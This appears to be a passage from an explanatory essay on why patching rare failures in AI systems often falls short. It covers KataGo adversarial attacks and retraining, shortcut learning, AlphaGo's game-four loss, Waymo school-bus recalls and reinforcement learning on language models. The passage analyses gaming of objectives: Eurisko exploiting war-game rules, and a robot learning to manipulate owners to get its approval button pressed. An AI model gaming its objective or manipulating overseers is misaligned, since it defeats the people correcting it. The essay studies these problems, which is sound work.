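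### Poor generalisation or displacement?

A program could keep losing after each patch because learning about new rings makes it forget the old ones. It might learn to avoid rings in one corner of the board, lose to an attacker that builds them in another, and then forget the first corner while learning about the second. This would be displacement, and the cycle of attacks and patches could continue indefinitely.

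Tseng and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. If the ninth defender had forgotten what it learned earlier, some of the earlier attackers would have started winning again, but it beat all of them. The researchers attribute this to the defender's training data, which still included games from every previous round. The defender lost to new rings because what it had learned did not generalize far enough beyond the rings it had trained on, so more training on old rings might do little to protect it.

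The experiment leaves open whether these patches displaced anything. Each round added training instead of dividing a fixed amount, and the defender could have used the 18% of games spent on attackers for ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept some loss of ordinary strength in return for better defence. KataGo's own patch uses so few games that any such loss is likely to be small. At the run's late-2026 pace of about 408,000 games a week, a 0.08% share would be about 330 games a week.

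When the old games disappear from training altogether, a network can improve on the new positions but get worse at the old ones. In 2023, KataGo's developers spent a few months training a network only on 9 by 9 boards, including many positions that the main networks misjudged. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes it as probably one of the strongest networks for that board size, even compared with newer ones, but warns that it will have lost the ability to evaluate other sizes accurately.

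Some patches last without causing obvious damage elsewhere. Early Go programs that learned by self-play often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag. According to a player in the forum thread about KataGo's patch, fixing this did not seem to create new blind spots, and later training on unusual ladders improved KataGo's reading of them without making it worse at normal ones. This is one player's impression, not a controlled test, but it is plausible because ladders have a much more regular structure than rings, so what a program learns from one ladder should apply more easily to others.

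### When one repair makes another fault worse

A repair can also make an existing fault more harmful without using up any budget. Li and colleagues (not the group that tested smaller search budgets) called this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma" in their 2023 study of image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories. A classifier often relies on shortcuts, which are cues that usually accompany the right answer in its training pictures but have no necessary connection to it. The study gave classifiers several misleading cues at once. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

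To see how this can happen, suppose the hospital robot's camera has to tell beds from laundry carts, which are equally common. In the training pictures, the colour of the floor and the presence or absence of a drip stand each point to the right answer 95% of the time. The classifier can also read the object's shape, but only with 90% accuracy. If the three cues' errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to give each cue ln(p/(1 − p)) votes, where p is its accuracy. The floor and the stand each get 2.94 votes, and the shape gets 2.20.

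With these weights, any two cues together outweigh the third. Engineers then notice that the classifier relies on the floor, so they retrain it on pictures in which floor colour is random. This leaves only the stand and the shape as cues, and when they conflict, the classifier always follows the stand. The table shows the classifier's error rate before the repair, after it, and after a further repair that also removes the stand as a cue.

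| Cues the classifier uses | Ordinary pictures | Only the floor misleads | Only the stand misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, stand and shape | 1.2% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Stand and shape | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After the first repair, a misleading floor no longer causes any mistakes, as the engineers intended. But errors when only the stand misleads rise from 10% to 100%, because the floor used to correct them. Removing both cues avoids the worst results but causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. An engineer who measured only the floor problem, or only ordinary pictures, would miss most of these effects.

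The survey mentions methods for removing several unwanted cues at once, such as deleting the parts of a network's internal representation that encode them. These methods need a list of the cues, and the problem is harder when some are unknown. A planner with an incomplete list of cases faces the same difficulty.

Classifiers are only indirect evidence about planners. A classifier makes a single judgement and has no search budget, so the harm in this example comes from removing one error that happened to offset another, not from displacement. Planners that use a learned guide could have the same problem, because the guide is a network that judges positions much as a classifier judges pictures. But a planner can also simulate what happens next, which may reveal the mistake before it acts. On the other hand, a patch can change which situations a planner meets, while a classifier has no influence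 over its pictures. If a patch makes KataGo avoid one kind of ring, its games will go in other directions, where a different weakness may matter more.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

These patches were all meant to improve a program's judgement. Engineers may instead patch the objective, by forbidding a plan or penalizing it. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, this often fails because a capable planner will take the most similar plan that is still allowed. Researchers call this plan the nearest unblocked strategy.

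Suppose the hospital robot's planner minimises travel time and finds a three-minute route through a treatment room, where the robot would disturb the patients. The engineers forbid that room. The planner then picks a 3.2-minute route through the recovery room next door, which would disturb the patients there. When the engineers forbid that room too, the planner picks a 3.5-minute route through a third. It chooses the corridor, which takes 4.16 minutes on average, only after the engineers have blocked every faster route. Each banned plan was the best available by the planner's measure, and similar plans are likely to score well for the same reasons.

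A larger search budget makes this problem worse, because a planner that examines every route will find the one through the recovery room, which it might never have found by examining only a few. By contrast, more search usually helps when the planner has skipped a case.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the planner must choose plans by their results, so that a substitute with the same results ranks equally well. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the substitutes. In noughts and crosses, engineers could forbid the centre square and check that no remaining square plays the same role, but nobody can check every plan available in a hospital. Third, the planner must lack a complete description of what people want. A chess program needs no endless list of forbidden moves, because the rules define a win exactly. In the robot's case, a five-minute penalty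 on any route that disturbs a patient would rule out all three rooms at once, but only if the planner could recognise every kind of disturbance.

In the early 1980s, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game tournament whose rules required each side to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. The program used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. Lenat reported that the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that rewarded a fleet for sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise have made it less agile. This is a single case, and it is better evidence that patches leave other loopholes than that the next plan will closely resemble the last, because sinking a ship isn't very similar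 to swapping it.

The KataGo contest closely resembles this argument, except that the attacker was the one looking for a substitute. KataGo always had the correct objective, which was to win. When a patch stopped one ring from working, further training led the attacker to a similar ring that still worked.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

One reply to the argument is that an agent might learn the general rule from many patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. After a third ban, on red vases, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vase. Even the first ban requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. With enough varied patches, an agent might work out restrictions that nobody had written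 down.

Supporters of this reply can point out that people easily generalize from a single correction. A child who gets into trouble for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Engineers who know a system well can also write fairly general patches from the start. And "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of colours, so a learner biased toward simple rules should find it.

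That last point can also count against the reply, because the rule the engineers want isn't always the simplest one that fits the evidence. If the robot's owners show approval by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits as well as "do what the owners want" and may be easier to learn. The robot could then learn to manipulate its owners instead of respecting the purpose of their bans.

KataGo's record suggests that the right generalisation can be hard to learn even when manipulation isn't possible. Its network trained on many kinds of ring, and the nine-round defender trained on a series of attackers, but neither learned a rule that worked against the next kind of ring. A novice can learn to defend against these attacks from a short explanation. But nine rounds are not many, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since training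 it to resist any fixed attack takes little computation. The main obstacle they identify is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation in their experiment as training the defender to resist them.

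## Rare cases in deployed systems

In the KataGo experiments, researchers trained attackers to find weaknesses, but the developers of a deployed system may learn of a weakness only when it causes a failure in public. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol in 2016, which can't show how often such failures happen, but its developers had the program's own estimates and had published a description of its search. Reports on Waymo's driverless cars cover dozens of incidents, enough to show whether a problem continued after a repair, but they contain very little about what the software was doing at the time.

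### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo had won the first three games of its five-game match against Lee, one of the best Go players in the world. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, describes the program as holding a strong position for the first half of game four. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

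Google, DeepMind's parent company, reported afterwards that move 78 had a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. It didn't explain which part of the program produced this figure, but the figure was probably the prior for Lee's move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of AlphaGo, in which the priors came from a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions. The figure would then be an estimate of how often such players would choose the move.

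After the opponent moves, the program Silver and colleagues describe keeps the part of its search tree below that move and discards the rest. If 60,000 of its 100,000 simulations passed through the reply it rated most likely, and the opponent plays that reply, the next search starts with those 60,000 already done. It starts almost from nothing if the opponent plays a move that the search has hardly visited.

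AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79, its reply to Lee Sedol's wedge, according to a time chart cited by players in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. The earlier version extended its search when the most visited move was not the one with the highest value, but Silver and colleagues mention no such extension for an unexpected move by the opponent.

AlphaGo's value network estimated the program's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate dropped sharply only at around move 87, according to posts by Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, on the day of the game. *Human outsmarts AI*, from us-patent.info, reproduces his posts.

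### Too few visits or a wrong valuation

One explanation for the loss is that AlphaGo had barely examined move 78 before Lee played it. A search may make hundreds of thousands of visits before it first tries a move with a prior of one in 10,000. But AlphaGo's searches were large. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts per second on each processor thread, and they describe a distributed version that used 1,202 processors. With one thread per processor, that would allow up to 72 million rollouts a minute, although delays elsewhere in the system would reduce this. Google also gives the one-in-10,000 figure for move 37 of game two, which AlphaGo found and played, so a very low prior didn't always keep a move out of its search.

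The other explanation is that AlphaGo's search reached the important positions but misjudged them. The late fall in its estimated chance of winning supports this. Once Lee had played move 78, that move's prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo ran a new search for each of moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before the estimate collapsed. Even so, those searches could have neglected a different move, since Lee's later moves and the correct reply to move 78 may also have had low priors.

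AlphaGo seems to have had a good reply to move 78. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond, an American professional, called the move brilliant on the day but became convinced after studying the game that it didn't work. If he was right, ignoring the move in advance was not a serious error in itself, since even a perfect search would have found that AlphaGo could answer it. The serious error came afterwards, when the program failed to find that answer. The position was hard for people too. According to the forum thread, at least one professional who followed the game didn't see the reply that players on the forum considered strongest.

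DeepMind's staff didn't settle on one explanation in public. At the press conference, which The Korea Times (2017) transcribed, Hassabis said the team was not yet sure what had happened. Hurley (2025) reports in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that the team then looked for a bug and found none. In June 2016 Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, gave a talk that players summarised in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. On a slide, he asked whether the answer had been too deep in the tree, and whether the value network had been weak because its training set contained too few similar positions.

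David Silver, who led the research, later combined the two explanations. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's sequence and then misjudged the resulting position. The team called lasting misjudgements of this kind delusions. They knew before the match that one occurred in about one game in five and could persist for tens of moves, so Silver predicted a score of 4–1. Misjudgement is therefore the likelier main cause, though too little search may have contributed. None of these accounts gives the number of visits that the correct reply received, which would be the most direct evidence. Many visits and a poor value would show that AlphaGo misjudged the reply, while almost no visits would show that the search neglected it.

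Huang also reported that the newest version answered move 78 correctly. Silver describes a broader test in *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), using 100 positions that had produced delusions in the program. AlphaZero evaluated all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team restarted training from new random settings, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

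This is good evidence that a general improvement can repair many cases at once. But the 100 positions could include only delusions the team had already found. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned from self-play, and its weakness to ring attacks remained until researchers trained a program to look for it. According to beSUCCESS, Silver had said after game four that internal evaluations alone rarely reveal such weaknesses.

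### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove past such buses. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), and Waymo had already updated all of them by 17 November.

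Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a chronology that starts on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall applies to software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. These dates suggest that the August release introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, the fault may have been a side effect of some other improvement, but the dates alone can't show this.

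Violations continued after the November update. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen in Austin, Texas, including at least four since the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Waymo replied that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that they did better around buses than human drivers. It refused the Austin district's request to stop operating while children travelled to and from school.

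On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry involves 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's notice, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

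The fact that most violations came after the repair doesn't show that it failed completely, because the period after it was longer. Suppose the count covers 13 school weeks before the repair and 36 after it, with the same number of bus encounters each week. If there was one violation a week before the repair and the repair halved the rate, there would be 13 violations before and 18 after, so 58% would come after the repair. In this example, the repair would have to cut the rate by more than 64% for most violations to fall in the earlier period. If the fleet was growing, the required cut would be larger. A proper estimate needs the number of encounters in each period, which the reports don't give.

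The incidents also had more than one cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on an incident from 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. The car then drove past, as did five other vehicles. A larger search budget would not have corrected the worker's answer. In the September incident, the car may instead have failed to detect the stop arm, assumed that the bus had finished unloading, or followed a rule that let it proceed too soon.

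### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, ten days after Waymo filed the recall, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars had to wait for an answer.

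By this account, the software had a rule for dark signals, but there were too few workers to answer the cars' requests. The workers' attention was also a fixed budget. Suppose 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for a worker. A car that needs help with a school bus joins the same queue, so requests about dark signals delay help with other cases.

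A planner that treated each dark signal as an independent rare event would badly underestimate the chance of such a queue, just as Goldman and Boddy's planner underestimated the chance that a blizzard would block both roads. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests during the next power cut, but it wouldn't help if some other event caused many cars to send requests at once.

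### The long tail and one-by-one repair

Waymo has since recalled its software for other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) concerns flooded lanes on faster roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns freeway construction zones. Such recalls illustrate the long-tail argument. Driving involves so many rare situations that together they are fairly common. If engineers fix them one at a time, starting with the most common, each fix prevents less trouble than the last.

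Suppose there are 10,000 rare situations, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Suppose also that a fleet makes 100,000 trips a week and meets one of these situations on one trip in 1,000, or 100 times a week.

| Situations repaired so far | Share of rare encounters covered | Share added by each repair since the previous row | How often the fleet meets the last one repaired |
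|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3% | Once a week |
| 100 | 53% | 0.26% | Once in 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 76% | 0.026% | Once in 2 years |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.0026% | Once in 19 years |

After 1,000 repairs, the fleet still encounters unrepaired situations about 24 times a week. The remaining situations are hard to discover because most come up less than once in two years. A very rare situation may still deserve an early repair if its stakes are high.

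The argument depends on how quickly frequency falls from one situation to the next. If the second most common situation occurred a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, the first ten repairs would cover 94% of the encounters, and one-by-one repair would work well. The public reports don't contain enough data to show which pattern is closer to real driving.

One reply is that after one car encounters a rare situation, a software update can prepare the whole fleet for it. In the first example, a single car making 100 trips a week would encounter the hundredth situation about once in 190 years, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter it about every ten weeks. But because the cars share software, a bad release can affect thousands of them at once.

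Another reply is that general improvements cover many situations, including some that nobody has listed. If an improvement halved the failures in every situation left after the first 100 repairs, it would prevent as many failures as the next 900 repairs combined. One example is braking hard for anything that suddenly enters the road, which would help with a child, a cyclist or a dog. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a stopped vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated with its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Some planners learn which rare behaviour of other drivers to simulate, which is another attempt at a general improvement.

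Both replies are reasonable, but general improvements don't always fix the cases that matter. A car that brakes well for obstacles may still drive past a stopped school bus, because the road ahead is clear and the car has to wait only because of a rule meant to protect children who may be about to cross.

### What logs and regression tests would show

Recall filings describe what a car did wrong but seldom explain why. The filing on flooded lanes is unusually detailed and states that a car may slow without stopping after it detects a lane that may be too deep to cross. Since the car detects the hazard, the fault is probably in how the software responds. The public reports on most of the school bus incidents give less detail than this.

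Engineers could separate the possible causes with a log of each incident that recorded whether the car detected the bus, its lights and its stop arm, which actions the planner evaluated, how it scored each one, and what any remote worker answered. If the car never detected the stop arm, the problem was perception. If the car detected it but the planner never evaluated waiting, either the search missed that option or the planner didn't have it. If the planner evaluated waiting but scored it too low, the scoring was wrong for that case or the planner lacked the right rule. Engineers could then replay the same sensor data with a larger search budget to see whether the decision changed.

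Displacement is harder to detect, and none of these reports measures it. The usual tool would be a regression test, in which engineers run the software on the same situations before and after each change. To detect displacement, the test has to include situations that the old version handled well. The 100 AlphaGo positions could show that the delusions had gone, but not whether the program had become worse elsewhere. Both versions also need the same computer and time limit, because a larger budget could hide the effect. Recording how much computation each part of the software uses would show whether the new case had taken effort from the old ones or the repair had harmed them in some other way.

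Such tests have to be large. If a school bus repair raised the failure rate in some other situation from 1% to 2%, engineers would need about 2,300 simulated encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. A fleet that met the situation once every ten weeks would take more than 400 years to collect that many on the road. For most rare cases, the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, and its reliability would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the case.

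## Large models in training: where learning effort goes

When a large language model learns by practice, what it works on next depends mostly on the model itself, because training can reward only the answers it produces. With a driverless car, engineers choose which rare situation to work on next.

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many different answers can solve the same problem, so the model's chance of solving it is the sum of their probabilities.

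A model gets its first probabilities by learning to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. In mathematics and programming, a checker can give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 is right, it scores 3.87 and each wrong answer scores −0.26, so training strongly favours the right one. If all 16 are wrong, each scores 0 and the problem has no direct effect on the model.

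Reinforcement learning on a language model resembles planning in that each answer is a path, the model's probabilities guide the search, and the number of samples is the search budget. But the samples are drawn directly from those probabilities, without the bonus that sends Monte Carlo tree search back to neglected moves. A planner also uses its search to choose one action, whereas training uses the samples to change the model's probabilities for every later problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs have learned Go from scratch, but language has so many possible sequences that a model needs its earlier training to produce anything worth rewarding. The probabilities learned in that earlier training also limit which answers the model tries.

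### An answer that training rarely samples

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.0001 of producing the only correct answer to a problem. A group of 16 samples includes that answer with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. Even if the model attempts the problem in 20 separate groups, the chance that training ever rewards the answer is about 3%.

With unlimited samples, the outcome would be very different. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

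Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is its new probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. As in Koopman's rule, the best division gives every answer the same return on a little more probability. That return is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, and setting it equal to a constant gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β).

With β = 0.1, an answer that started with a probability of 0.0001 overtakes one that started at 0.5 only if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 0.85. A rare correct answer with a reward of 1 would therefore overtake a common wrong answer with a reward of 0, but not a common, partly right answer with a reward of 0.3. With β = 0.2, the rare answer's reward would have to be higher by more than 1.7, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1.

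With β = 0.1, the formula raises the correct answer's probability from 0.01% to 69% if every other answer earns 0. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses this kind of calculation to argue that models lose rare correct answers because training draws too few samples, not because the objective disfavours them. Before a rare answer is sampled, updates from other problems can make it even rarer, since the same network is trained on all the problems.

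### One attempt and many

Researchers measure such losses by comparing the original and trained models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They then average pass@k over the problems in a test. The table shows how training could raise pass@1 but lower pass@256 on a made-up test of two problems.

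| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Problem B hardly affects pass@1 before or after training. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves it and the trained model usually doesn't.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on.

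| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain in pass@1 is much larger than the loss in pass@256, so training helps a user who wants one answer. But between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

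Given many attempts at a 30-question mathematics contest, the original version of a similar model solved 23 questions. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could have inflated the original model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23.

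The researchers also increased the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one. Making the trained model's output as varied as the original's didn't close the gap either, so its probabilities had shifted in a way that more randomness couldn't undo.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reversal in a newer model with 14 billion parameters. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 questions, that fall would be one question, so this result is weaker evidence than the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

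### Practice on problems the model already solves

Much of the effort in training can also go to problems the model already solves reliably. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. Problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 16.0% of the training at first and 64.3% by the end. On two harder tests, the last 15 epochs raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

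The value of further practice on a problem depends on how many attempts the user will make. A small increase in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For one attempt, the rate is 1 for every problem. For 256 attempts, it is about 198 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is one in eight. A problem that the model solves in one of eight samples therefore has almost nothing left to gain on pass@256, but ordinary training still devotes effort to it.

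*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why this practice can harm performance on other problems. The theory treats the model as a mixture of solution strategies, with the same mixture used on every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's share by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

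Suppose strategy A solves seven problems out of ten, strategy B solves the other three, and the model starts by using each half the time. With τ = 10, A's share rises to 98%, leaving 2% for B. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 69%, but pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 78% because the model now rarely tries B, the only strategy that solves the other three problems.

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The proof needs that condition, although the paper's title suggests that this always happens. If a third strategy solved all ten problems, the model could switch to it without lowering any success rate, much as one detour method helped the hospital robot with two doors. The model could also avoid the loss by learning which problems need A and which need B. In Liu's theory, success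 rates never fall if every problem has its own probabilities and training uses enough samples. Real models are somewhere in between, since they adapt to each problem but use the same network for all of them.

### Evidence that training adds solutions

*ProRL* (2025) argued that longer training can let a model solve some problems that the original model can't solve even in a very large number of attempts. Its method penalizes the trained model for moving away from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference so the trained model can keep changing.

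Four ProRL researchers then helped test its released models more widely in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the second version of the trained model with the original model on 3,404 questions, mostly with thousands of attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the original did not, while the original solved 175 that the trained model did not.

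The trained model's advantage varied greatly between tasks. On a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% with one attempt, compared with the original's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the original solved 40%. On three other types of puzzle, it kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. These results support ProRL's claim that training can add solutions, but losses were more common than gains.

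Clearer evidence of new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had learned. The model had to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". The harder problems needed more steps than would fit within the answer length limit.

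On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the original model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had started to combine steps, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a". The researchers could check every replacement against the rules and found that the trained model increasingly used valid shortcuts.

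They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 over-length problems within 16 attempts, whereas its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that neither its examples nor its training problems had required. The length limit caused part of the original models' difficulty, so they might have solved more of these problems without shortcuts if allowed longer answers.

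Even with reinforcement learning, the small model never reliably developed the shortcuts when the first stage of training contained few chains of shortening steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models needed a little early exposure to rare contexts before they could extend their reasoning to them.

Evidence from models that search for information is weaker. Among questions that need two linked searches, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found five that only the trained model solved in 64 attempts and one that only the original solved. If each model were equally likely to win each of these six questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. However, on all five questions that only the trained model solved, the original model found the first fact but didn't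 use it correctly in the second search.

### How much of the gain is new?

The largest 2026 comparison here covers 20 released models and attributes most of their improvement to better use of existing abilities. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing an answer before the length limit
- being right more often when an answer is finished
- solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems lost in the same way

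In four of the twenty comparisons, the original model often reached the length limit used in training before it finished answering physics problems. Finishing more answers accounted for 7.8 points of the average gain in those four comparisons, and being right more often accounted for 0.2. In the other sixteen, finishing more answers accounted for 0.2 points and being right more often for 3.2. Problems that the original models had never solved added at most 2.1 points to any model's score on any of the four test sets.

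Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. After Yang sampled more and read the answers, only 3.5% of the problems still looked like real gains. But the original models had all already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, judged by its single most likely answer. Given up to 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

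Together, these studies make it unlikely that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly adds new solutions in models like the ones tested. It does sometimes add them, and the artificial language and the circuit problems are good examples.

### Rewarding rare correct answers

Training can instead favour the rare answers it would otherwise neglect. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied a model that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Ordinary GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. Those rare proofs had appeared among the samples, so too few samples can't fully explain why they were neglected.

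The researchers therefore reduced the reward for common proofs. Of 32 sampled proofs, the most likely loses about a quarter of its reward if correct, while the least likely loses almost nothing. Wrong proofs still get zero. The researchers also strengthened the penalty for diverging from the original model and trained the model twice on each batch. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model solved 7,707, the ordinary method solved 7,860 and the revised method solved 8,065.

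In a larger run, the revised method raised pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. An existing model, trained from the same starting model with ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 87.5%, so the new reward's advantage may be small. The revised method also slightly lowered the success rate with one or two attempts, as one would expect when probability moves to rarer proofs.

A model can also learn from its failed answers. According to *CoRPO* (2025), earlier work found that penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, improved pass@k for both small and large k. Yuan and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so a problem on which all eight samples failed could still change the model by making those answers less likely. When they trained only on such problems, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

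If the model never samples a correct answer, developers can supply one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

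### Proofs of long-open problems

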